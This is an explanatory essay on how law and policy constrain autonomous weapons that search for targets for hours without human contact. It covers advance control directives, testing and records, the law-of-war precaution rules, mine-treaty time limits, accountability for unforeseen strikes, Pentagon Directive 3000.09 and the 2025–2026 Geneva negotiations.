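The CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, shows how a weapon can depend on its settings when human approval of each attack is not practical. It was a capsule moored in deep water that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when the sounds matched its settings. Its designers meant it to ignore ships on the surface. If the mine could detect submarines within a circle 3 km wide (an invented figure), a submarine moving at 18 km/h would cross that circle in ten minutes, leaving little time to consult anyone, even with a good link.

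People could therefore control such a mine almost entirely through decisions they made before laying it: where to put it, which sounds would trigger it, and how long it would stay active. Its single torpedo limited it to one strike. These are serious limits, and deep water contains far fewer objects that could be mistaken for a target than a road does. But a submarine's sound may not reveal which side it belongs to, or whether the two sides have signed a ceasefire since the mine was laid. A timer that shuts the mine down would limit that danger.

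Unarmed vehicles have a milder version of the same problem. Devitt notes that a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles could damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters even when a commander has authorised only a crossing.

### Decisions recorded before the mission

Devitt designed her advance control directives for weapons that operate out of contact, or too fast or too slowly for people to follow. Each is a signed document setting out what the weapon may do while nobody can intervene. It would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover legal rules, safety procedures, how to recover a damaged weapon, and which records to keep.

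Before the mission, a commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, and they set out in a directive what the weapon should do in each. During the mission, the weapon compares what it senses with the information it had at launch and the situations in the directive, then follows the matching instruction. When contact returns, it provides a record of what it did, and the team can use the results to improve the next directive.

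A team might use a directive to decide in advance that a weapon must not strike a launcher within 300 metres of a moving bus, or that it must stop if it has found nothing after two hours. Without a directive, an engineer might settle such questions in the software, or nobody might settle them.

The main objection to Devitt's proposal is that no directive can foresee every change. She acknowledges a wealth of evidence that the medical directives behind her proposal have not been linked to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. The problem may be worse in war. She cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British, and the Prussian general Moltke's warning that no plan reliably survives the first meeting with the enemy's main force.

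Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour of an important change that the directive does not cover. The chance that at least one such change has occurred is 26% after six hours and 71% after a day.

She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions that people understand well. That answer works if the weapon can detect a change in circumstances and stops when no instruction fits. But if its sensors cannot detect the change, as with a ceasefire or a family that has moved into a house during the night, the weapon will find a matching situation in the directive and follow the wrong instruction.

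When a patient's directive doesn't fit the circumstances, a doctor or relative at the bedside can interpret it, but a weapon out of contact has nobody to interpret its instructions. The medical comparison is also limited because patients make choices about their own bodies, while a commander signs a document that puts other people's lives at risk.

In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control at the point of use, including during a specific attack. She would probably not accept a directive as a substitute for this later control. On a mission without a communications link, nobody can exercise control during the attack, so a state that accepts her view would have to avoid such missions, or at least confine them to places and targets where very little can change.

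Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, people should write down the justification and sign it. She does not argue that a directive makes a mission acceptable. She adds that a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot be morally responsible for the result. A directive is therefore most useful as a set of reasons to stop, with an expiry time, and least useful as a licence to strike in any situation its drafters imagined.

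### Testing the controls and keeping records

Every figure in the examples depends on error rates that testers must measure. If software makes no mistakes on n independent look-alikes, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A clean test on 300 look-alikes therefore supports a rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% requires a clean test on about 3,000. The tests must be independent, so 300 pictures of the same ten tractors would not count as 300 tests.

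The choice of test objects matters as much as their number. Article 36 describes a weapon that recognises the heat of vehicle engines in general. If testers tried it only on armoured vehicles, they might tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. That would be true but dangerously incomplete, because the weapon could also attack delivery vans.

The ICRC distinguishes a system's reliability, meaning how seldom it fails, from its predictability, meaning how well people can foresee what it will do in particular circumstances. A weapon might fly for a thousand hours without a fault and still do something unexpected when it encounters a vehicle its designers never considered. Tests can reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because engineers cannot try every situation.

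Boulanin and colleagues also recommend trials with the people who will use the weapon, since controls may fail in practice. For a long mission, a realistic trial would last as long as the mission, include hours with nothing to see, and break the link when the reviewers need it. It would measure the share of false alerts that reviewers reject in the sixth hour, because their approval is a much weaker safeguard if they reject 40% than if they reject 80%. A software update can make the results obsolete, and *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying each weapon's legal review to a registered version of its software.

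Records cannot stop a strike that has already happened, but they can reveal a control that does not work in practice. In the example, 62.5% of alerts are false. If a log shows that a reviewer approved 95% of all alerts, they must have approved at least 92% of the false ones. For re-authorisation, the log would need to record what new evidence each renewal relied on, because a list of renewal times would not show whether anyone had learned anything new.

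The log's purpose affects what it contains. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* asks whether a system keeps its log for debugging, training, incident review or evidence. An engineer looking for a fault may need only sensor readings, but an investigator also needs to know who approved the strike and what that person could see. Operators may explain their reasons less freely if they expect a prosecutor to read them.

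A munition usually destroys its own records when it strikes. An armed force can still store the settings and the directive at the base before launch, which requires no link. The image that triggered a strike survives only if the weapon transmits it before impact, and a crew that has kept radio silence for six hours may not want the weapon to transmit.

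## What does the law of war require when the facts may change after launch?

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, sets no general limit on how long a weapon may search for a target. Its rules apply to attacks and to the people who plan, order and carry them out. A commander who launches a weapon on a long search has to apply these rules before anyone knows what the weapon will hit, or when. Lawyers disagree about how far a commander can do this.

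### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A lorry may meet this test at nine o'clock, when it is taking troops to the front, but it does not meet it at eleven if it is then carrying a family.

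The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect harm to civilians and their property that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio between the two. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the number of deaths does not determine whether the attack was proportionate.

The duty to take precautions puts these principles into practice. It is set out mainly in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or specially protected, or that the harm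 would be excessive, the attackers must call off or halt the attack.

"Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's online casebook says these considerations include the safety of the attacker's own forces, the available alternatives, and the need to save some weapons for more important targets. It adds that the extra safety for troops must be in proportion to the extra risk for civilians.

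The drafters chose the feasibility standard deliberately. Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that one draft would have required planners to "ensure" that they had identified targets as military objectives. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute duty, and the conference settled on requiring what was feasible. A strike on the wrong target therefore does not prove that anyone broke the rule.

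The drafters also anticipated that information might be out of date by the time of an attack. A 1973 commentary explained that those who launch an attack needed a duty separate from the planners' because earlier observations might be partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly since. The drafters probably had in mind pilots and gun crews, who could still hold their fire, but with an autonomous weapon there may be nobody who can.

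### Which states does Article 57 bind?

By April 2010, 169 states had accepted the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), and a few more have joined since. Russia, China, Ukraine, Britain and France are parties, but the United States, Israel, Turkey, India, Pakistan and Iran are not. The makers of the Switchblade, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 are based in the United States, Israel and Turkey respectively.

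Customary law still binds states outside the Protocol. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC matches each duty in Article 57 with a customary rule, and its casebook describes the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities as applying in both international and civil wars. The United States has criticised the study behind the ICRC's list, but Sari notes that its Law of War Manual requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target. A state outside the Protocol can dispute the wording and how sure an attacker must be, but it can hardly claim that attackers have no duty to check their targets.

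### Six hours over a district

At 06:00 a commander activates a weapon that will search a district for mobile rocket launchers until noon. His staff have seen no civilians on the roads. At 08:30 refugees from a shelled town drive in on lorries and tractors. At 10:00 the weapon strikes. If it mistook a refugee lorry for a launcher, the strike raises the question of whether the commander did enough to verify the target. If it hit a real launcher that families had stopped beside, the main question is proportionality.

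Under the ICRC's demanding test, the commander had to judge at 06:00 whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it was active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. He should have foreseen the refugees if the only road out of the shelled town runs through the district, but he probably could not have if they came over a mountain pass that everyone believed snow had closed.

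He also had to know what could set the weapon off. In the ICRC's view, anyone who activates a weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is carrying out an indiscriminate attack, meaning one liable to strike military and civilian objects without distinction. The law forbids such an attack even if it happens to hit a launcher.

An attacker cannot treat a whole district as the target. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. It refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

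How sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful depends partly on national standards, which Sari collects. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation.

The earlier model of a search among look-alikes shows how a weapon can meet Norway's standard at launch and fail it later. With the original numbers, 37.5% of strikes are correct, which fails the standard from the start. If the software misreads 0.1% of look-alikes instead of 1%, the share of correct strikes at launch is 86%. But if the launcher leaves after two hours on average, and the weapon has raised no alert so far, that share falls below half after about two and a half hours and to about 4% by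 the end of the sixth hour. Under Norway's standard, the commander could justify a search of two and a half hours, but not one of six hours without new information. The inputs are invented, and no court seems to have applied a standard of proof to a search in this way, but the calculation suggests how a legal adviser could derive a time limit from a rule that doesn't state one.

### Must he keep watching?

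Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel an attack when a problem "becomes apparent", but does not specify to whom. Under most readings of the rule, a commander cannot avoid this duty by choosing not to look at anything after launch. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on IHL, holds that parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, argues that an attacker must be able to assess the expected harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

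Military manuals take a similar view of planned targets. According to Sari, the British manual requires constant review of target lists, because a headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting a target on an approved list does not satisfy the duty to verify it. The Norwegian manual also requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of them.

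The duty to watch extends only to what is feasible. If a surveillance drone is already filming the district, someone has to watch the footage and report what it shows. If the commander's only drone is guarding a trapped platoon, he may be entitled to leave it there. But if he knows at launch that nobody will be watching in the third hour, he has a reason to choose a shorter search or a smaller area.

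Others share this duty. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that the precautions could realistically concern only senior commanders. Under the British manual, responsibility now extends from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and depends on whether a person has any discretion in how the attack proceeds. An operator who sees the refugees at 08:35 and can call off the weapon has that discretion.

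### Can cutting the link excuse him?

The person who launches a weapon makes several choices before losing the communications link to it, and the law of war applies to those choices. It does not require him to recall the weapon after the link is lost, because he no longer can.

| Why there is no link at 08:30 | What the law asks about |
|---|---|
| The enemy jams it | Whether he expected jamming, and what he had set the weapon to do |
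| The crew switched it off to hide its position | Whether the danger to the crew justified the added risk to civilians |
| He switched it off to avoid bad news | Whether he acted in good faith |
| The weapon never had one | Whether he could have used another weapon |

A commander has less excuse for failing to take precautions because of jamming if the jamming was predictable. If he expects to lose contact with the weapon within an hour, he must judge its search on the assumption that nobody will be able to stop it. Hiding the crew's position is a legitimate reason for cutting contact, because the safety of his own troops counts in deciding which precautions are feasible, but it is a poor reason if the crew could have moved to safety and reconnected. Switching off the link to avoid learning about civilians serves no military purpose, so he can't use the loss of contact to argue that precautions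 were unfeasible.

The choice of weapon matters most when a munition, such as the Harpy, has no two-way link. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the commander had a munition with a camera and an operator that could have carried out the attack, the rules may have required him to use it. If he had only the weapon without a link, he could still have launched it later, limited it to a shorter flight, or decided not to launch it.

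### What counts as one attack?

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". It does not settle whether a six-hour search with several strikes is one attack or many, or whether the attack begins at 06:00 or at 10:00.

The organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, has made the fullest case for keeping attacks small. In a background paper (Article 36, 2016), the organisation's managing partner, Richard Moyes, calls the attack the unit over which people must make legal judgements. He accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but argues that it needs some boundary in time, space or purpose. Otherwise, a commander could approve a whole operation as lawful even if some of its individual strikes were not.

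A commander who judges several strikes as one attack might approve, without noticing, a strike they would have refused on its own. Suppose a district contains six launchers. Five are in open fields, and striking all five would kill about one civilian in total. The sixth is beside a school full of refugees, and striking it would kill about 15. Taken together, the strikes would kill about 16 civilians, an average of fewer than three per launcher, although nearly all the deaths would come from the strike beside the school.

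Moyes makes a similar argument about time. People can assess the risk to civilians more accurately when they judge specific events over a short period and a small area than when they judge a whole district until noon. He fears that if armies come to treat ever longer and wider searches as single attacks, people will still formally judge each attack, but each judgement will cover too much to mean much. National reviews of new weapons would not prevent this, because reviewers apply the same legal tests that the new weapons would have weakened.

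Michael Schmitt, Jeffrey Thurnher and William Boothby, who have all worked as military lawyers, are more permissive. They hold that a lawful judgement at launch can be enough if the commander reasonably expects the conditions it relied on to last. In *A Reply to the Critics*, Schmitt objects that Human Rights Watch blurred the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and lawful weapons used unlawfully. On this view, the length of a search affects whether a particular use of the weapon is lawful. Six hours may be acceptable over open sea where the only ships are warships, but unacceptable over a road that refugees might take.

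Long-range missiles appear to support them, since nobody calls a strike unlawful merely because the missile flew for an hour after the last decision. Article 36 partly answers this by distinguishing ordinary missiles and shells, which a commander applies to a "where and when" that he has judged to contain the target, from searching weapons, which apply force to a "what" at a time and place that nobody has assessed. The information behind a missile strike can go out of date, as in Minab, but somebody at least had a particular building to check.

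The two camps are closer in practice than in principle. According to Sari, Boothby thinks autonomous attack decisions are unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians. Article 36 concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on such weapons. Both camps would probably condemn the six-hour search if refugees were likely to be in the area. They would disagree about a district that had been empty for weeks. Schmitt's side could rely on the expectation that it would stay empty, while Moyes would object that nobody had judged any particular target.

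### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and strikes a person or object as a separate attack, but says every such attack starts when the weapon is activated. Only people can make the assessments that the law requires, and they can make them only before the weapon starts to select targets, so the attack must begin at activation for the rules on attacks to govern their decision. The ICRC finds support in the rules on landmines, under which several duties that normally apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone steps on it.

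On this account, the commander cannot use a total across strikes to obscure the harm to the school. The exception is when several strikes serve a single combined objective, such as destroying an air-defence network. He may then count each strike's contribution to that objective as part of its military advantage, but the combined operation must be a finite event with defined limits.

On the ICRC's view, the attack began at 06:00, so it was already under way when the refugees arrived, and the duty to cancel applied all morning. Other lawyers place the start later. Sari cites Diego Mauri's view that an attack begins when a weapon releases force against a selected target. On that view there was no attack to cancel at 08:30, though the planners' duty to verify would still have applied.

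From this reasoning the ICRC concludes that a commander can make such a broad judgement only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians, and it wants states to write these limits into a treaty. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the weak point, because the ICRC gives no probability at which a change becomes foreseeable, and perhaps no legal text could. A cautious lawyer could say that refugees are foreseeable in any war, which would make almost every long search over land unlawful, while a permissive one could call each particular group of refugees unforeseeable.

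### Can anyone verify a target before the weapon finds it?

Sari replies that the ICRC has misunderstood the duty to verify. In his analysis, the duty has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target falls into a lawful category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the earlier steps. Deciding that rocket launchers are military objectives does not confirm that the object on the road is a launcher and not a lorry. At 06:00 the commander has no particular object to check, so he cannot complete the duty at activation, however careful he is.

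Anyone who insists that machines may never make legal assessments must then either conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful or accept that a machine may carry out part of the verification. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti draw the first conclusion, although the ICRC and most states do not go that far. Sari prefers the second option. Article 57 places the duty on those who plan or decide, but he reads it as leaving open which tools they may use to fulfil it.

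He compares the Harpy with a weapon that uses a camera. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its emissions, the same feature that puts the radar in the lawful category, so little judgement is left to the machine. A weapon with a camera has to rely on substitutes such as shape. His example is the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided munition that can learn to recognise types of target, though in standard use an operator assigns it a particular one. The weaker the connection between the shape and the legal category, the less reliable the machine's share of the verification. In the six-hour case, that share would be more reliable for a launcher that has just fired than for a long vehicle under a tarpaulin.

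Sari applies the same reasoning to proportionality. Nobody can weigh the harm around a target before knowing which target it is, so this assessment must also happen after activation. He sees three options. A person can make the assessment, which requires a communications link and takes time. The weapon can make it, but few experts believe current software is capable of this. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects civilians nearby, which is simpler but would greatly reduce its military usefulness. Avoiding all civilian property would be even harder.

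His account of verification is convincing, because the text refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and not to types of objective. His argument on proportionality seems too strict. That rule concerns expected harm, which a commander can estimate without yet knowing where the strikes will occur, just as an insurer estimates losses from fires that have not started. If the estimate is poor, the fault lies in the decision to launch.

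Sari's view could be stricter than the ICRC's test in the refugees' case, even though it might look easier on armies because it lets machines do some of the checking. If nobody foresaw the refugees, the launch would probably be lawful under the ICRC's test, provided that the commander cancelled the attack if he found out about them. On Sari's reading, the duties still apply at 10:00, and those who planned the attack must have given some person or device the ability to fulfil them. A weapon that could detect launchers but not families, with no link to anyone who could, would not meet that requirement.

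### What the mine treaties say about time

States have set time limits for unattended weapons before. The oldest are in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, adopted after drifting mines sank merchant ships in the Russo-Japanese War. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to a UN convention on conventional weapons, sets them for landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery.

| Treaty | Weapon | Requirement |
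|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII | Unanchored contact mine | Harmless within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it |
| Hague Convention VIII | Anchored contact mine | Harmless as soon as it breaks loose |
| Hague Convention VIII | Torpedo | Harmless once it has missed |
| Amended Protocol II | Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine | At most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days |
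| Amended Protocol II | Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mine | As far as feasible, disables itself, with a backup for when it no longer serves its purpose |

Under Amended Protocol II, up to 100 of every 1,000 scattered anti-personnel mines could still be dangerous after a month, but no more than one after four months. Most states found this insufficient and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. Several states outside Additional Protocol I, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey, have accepted Amended Protocol II. Their objections to Additional Protocol I therefore do not extend to every fixed time limit on a weapon.

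None of these rules applies directly to a drone in flight. Amended Protocol II covers munitions that lie on, under or near the ground and explode when someone approaches. Sari distinguishes a mine, which stays in place until something sets it off, from a Harpy, which searches for a target.

The method behind these rules carries over to long-duration autonomous weapons. The Hague time limit runs from when control ends rather than from launch, which would suit a munition that has lost its link. The torpedo rule comes closest to the six-hour search because it requires torpedoes that miss their target to disarm before they can hit something else. Amended Protocol II adds a measurable failure rate and a backup, so that the limit does not depend on one mechanism.

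The time limits for mines cannot simply be applied to weapons that search for targets. A mine drifting at 3 km/h is still within 3 km of its starting point after an hour, whereas a drone flying at 100 km/h could be 100 km away. A month may be tolerable for a scattered minefield if soldiers can mark it and warn people, but a weapon that searches moving traffic for a month would meet new civilians every day. A time limit also does not make every use within it lawful. Soldiers must still satisfy distinction and proportionality when they lay a mine that works for 29 days, and they would have to do the same when launching a drone with a six-hour timer.

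### Who answers for an unforeseen strike?

The weapon cannot bear responsibility, since IHL places obligations on people, states and armed groups. The draft text in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons includes the same point. After an unforeseen strike, whether the commander committed a crime is a separate question from whether his state broke the law, and the answers can differ.

Criminal liability depends mainly on what the commander knew and intended. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they should have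 known about. That rule is hard to apply here because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war, whether or not anyone intended harm, and may owe compensation for them. Article 57 requires feasible precautions but doesn't require that they succeed, so a state whose forces took every feasible precaution may not have broken any rule, even though refugees died.

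| What the commander knew | War crime by the commander? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| He knew the refugees were coming and expected clearly excessive harm | Probably | Yes |
| He ignored a report that he could easily have read | Only if a court finds recklessness and accepts it as enough | Probably |
| He learned of the refugees at 08:35, could recall the weapon, and did not | Possibly, though the case would rest on a failure to act | Yes |
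| Neither he nor his staff could have foreseen them or stopped the weapon | No | Probably not |

These answers are general, and a court would also look at the harm, the military advantage and the treaties that applied. National military law can punish negligence that no international court would treat as a war crime.

The last row is the responsibility gap that critics of autonomous weapons often describe. Ordinary weapons produce it too. People made every decision in the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, and the inspector general found no violation of law. A long autonomous search could make such outcomes more common because it leaves more time for something unforeseen to happen. The gap narrows with repetition. Once headquarters learns that a weapon hit a refugee lorry at 10:00, a similar strike at 11:00 is foreseeable, and so is one on the next mission.

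## What limits on duration and human control do states accept?

The law of war sets no maximum number of hours for a search, so a firm limit has to come from a state's own rules or a new agreement between states. The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do without an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must also show that a weapon completes its engagements within the time frame and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a two-way link, such as the Harpy, cannot get that input, so its only option is to end the engagement.

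This rule requires the weapon to stay within the time and area the commander intends, but it does not limit how long or how large those can be. If a commander intends a six-hour search over a whole district, a strike in the sixth hour is within the time frame. The directive does not define "appropriate", which lets the Pentagon ask for less supervision over open sea than over a town. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They can question a long search at either review, but both reviews cover a type of weapon rather than a particular mission.

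On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Seven weeks after the order, Tan argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. The requirements described above date from 2023, and a revision may change them. For long missions, changes to the wording on time frame and area would matter most, because little else in the directive concerns duration.

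The Pentagon is also planning a headquarters to field uncrewed systems faster. It should start operating by October 2027, and its approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo's milestones cover guidance to the forces, career fields, purchasing authority and the choice of a commander, but not human oversight. The directive applies to combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. The headquarters could help by setting one standard for renewing permission to strike, but its main task is to field systems quickly and at scale, which gives it little reason to shorten their searches for targets.

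### The Geneva drafts

States discuss common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including the one with time limits for scattered mines. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years.

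Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) notes that the group had already concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, provided that states should ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting target types, "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It also called for a defined perimeter and for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that disable themselves. The draft used "should" throughout and set no maximum for duration or any other limit.

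The group officially adopted its final text on 4 September 2026. The chair had stopped the clock that afternoon, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The evidence that the limit on duration survived is indirect. When the chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he said one paragraph was in essence in line with the 2023 report, according to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The transcript omits the paragraph's letter, but he mentioned it just before the measure on mission parameters, the same place the limit on duration had stood in December. Neither Human Rights Watch nor France mentioned duration in their lists of what the final text lost. France's list appears in the United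 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

At the same meeting, however, Panama regretted the loss of some measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and delegates were still changing the text on the last night. The limit probably survived in some form, but confirming its wording requires the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

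The table shows what happened to the provisions that matter most for long missions.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | Included | Probably kept |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Gone by the July 2026 draft |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Included | Deleted on 3 September |
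| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Included | Missing from the final text, according to France |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not included | In the July draft, then removed |

Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that in January some participants in an online consultation wanted the language on predictability and reliability, shown in the last row, restored. It was back in the text by July. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in the law of war, and the final text omits them. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The omission is serious for a long search, because a commander has to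 predict what the weapon will do in conditions nobody has yet seen, and an investigator later has to trace what it did.

The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was deleted for a different reason. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. He left the matter to future negotiations.

### Which weapons the text covers

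The adopted definition depends on what a weapon can do. In a United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, the chair said for the record that a weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon determines what to strike. The definition covers a weapon that searches within a class.

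This is close to the American distinction between "those tanks" and "any tank of this type in the valley". The text therefore still covers a six-hour search when the commander specifies rocket launchers as the target. The test of capability could also cover loitering munitions that normally need an operator's approval but are able to strike without it. How many it covers would depend on who establishes what the software can do, and manufacturers have reasons to keep that vague.

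The text is not binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, thought that negotiators had weakened it, mostly in the final hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

### Does control have to last for the whole mission?

Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the consensus only after recording its own interpretation of the text. It said that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that "must" reflects only duties each state already has, which matters because Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

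Other governments have taken similar positions. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts either real-time supervision or control through operating limits that people set beforehand. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide its form. Italy described the control in the adopted text as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

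China's 2022 working paper listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no person controls it at any stage of its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, so a munition that nobody can recall for nine hours would be acceptable if it attacked only radars and did not learn. The criterion that nobody can stop the weapon is directly relevant to long missions, but it has little effect because the other four must also be met.

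None of these positions rules out a limit on duration. People set a timer before launch, and it works without a radio link, so a government that rejects constant supervision can still accept one. This may explain why the idea has lasted since 2023 while more demanding language has not. But a state may also regard a very long timer as sufficient control. Turkey's reading would allow a person to authorise an entire six-hour search of a district at the start, even though refugees might arrive in the third hour.

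### Is existing law enough?

In March 2026 a Reuters report in ThePrint listed Russia and the United States among the states that oppose new binding instruments because they think existing law suffices. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm caused by force. Both governments prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters, and the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise their judgement.

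The American delegation argued more fully for going slowly. It wanted several years of work by legal and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges in which states would explain how they apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges could keep a text up to date with technology and build confidence among rivals. But the delegation also said the group needed more time on issues that included how existing rules apply to the use of autonomous weapons. If experts have not agreed on that after more than ten years, existing law may be sufficient in principle and still leave a commander without a clear answer about a six-hour search.

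Austria also warned that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, a majority. Supporters want different things. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments, while South Africa wanted negotiations but cautioned against moving them outside the Convention. France could accept a negotiating mandate but would settle for one that everybody would support.

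India, which has used loitering munitions against a neighbour, asked for enough time to continue deliberating and stressed that states face different security conditions. Britain welcomed the September text and wanted a new mandate with broad support, but did not commit itself to a treaty. China supported continuing to develop rules within the Convention and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate.

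The most specific proposals come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC defended the draft ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These would add to the limits on time and place that the ICRC already wanted in a treaty.

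The ICRC had a practical reason for each addition. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of striking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also feared that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. For objects, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to normal service before the strike. There is no similar doubt about whether a tank is still a military target.

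The rule on target type would have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, if that drone counts as autonomous. It would also prevent an army from using an autonomous weapon against a commandeered civilian lorry, even while the lorry was carrying ammunition, which would benefit an enemy that fights mainly from such vehicles. The rule would not protect a farmer whose tractor the software mistook for a tank, even though the weapon's users had aimed only at military objects.

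### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

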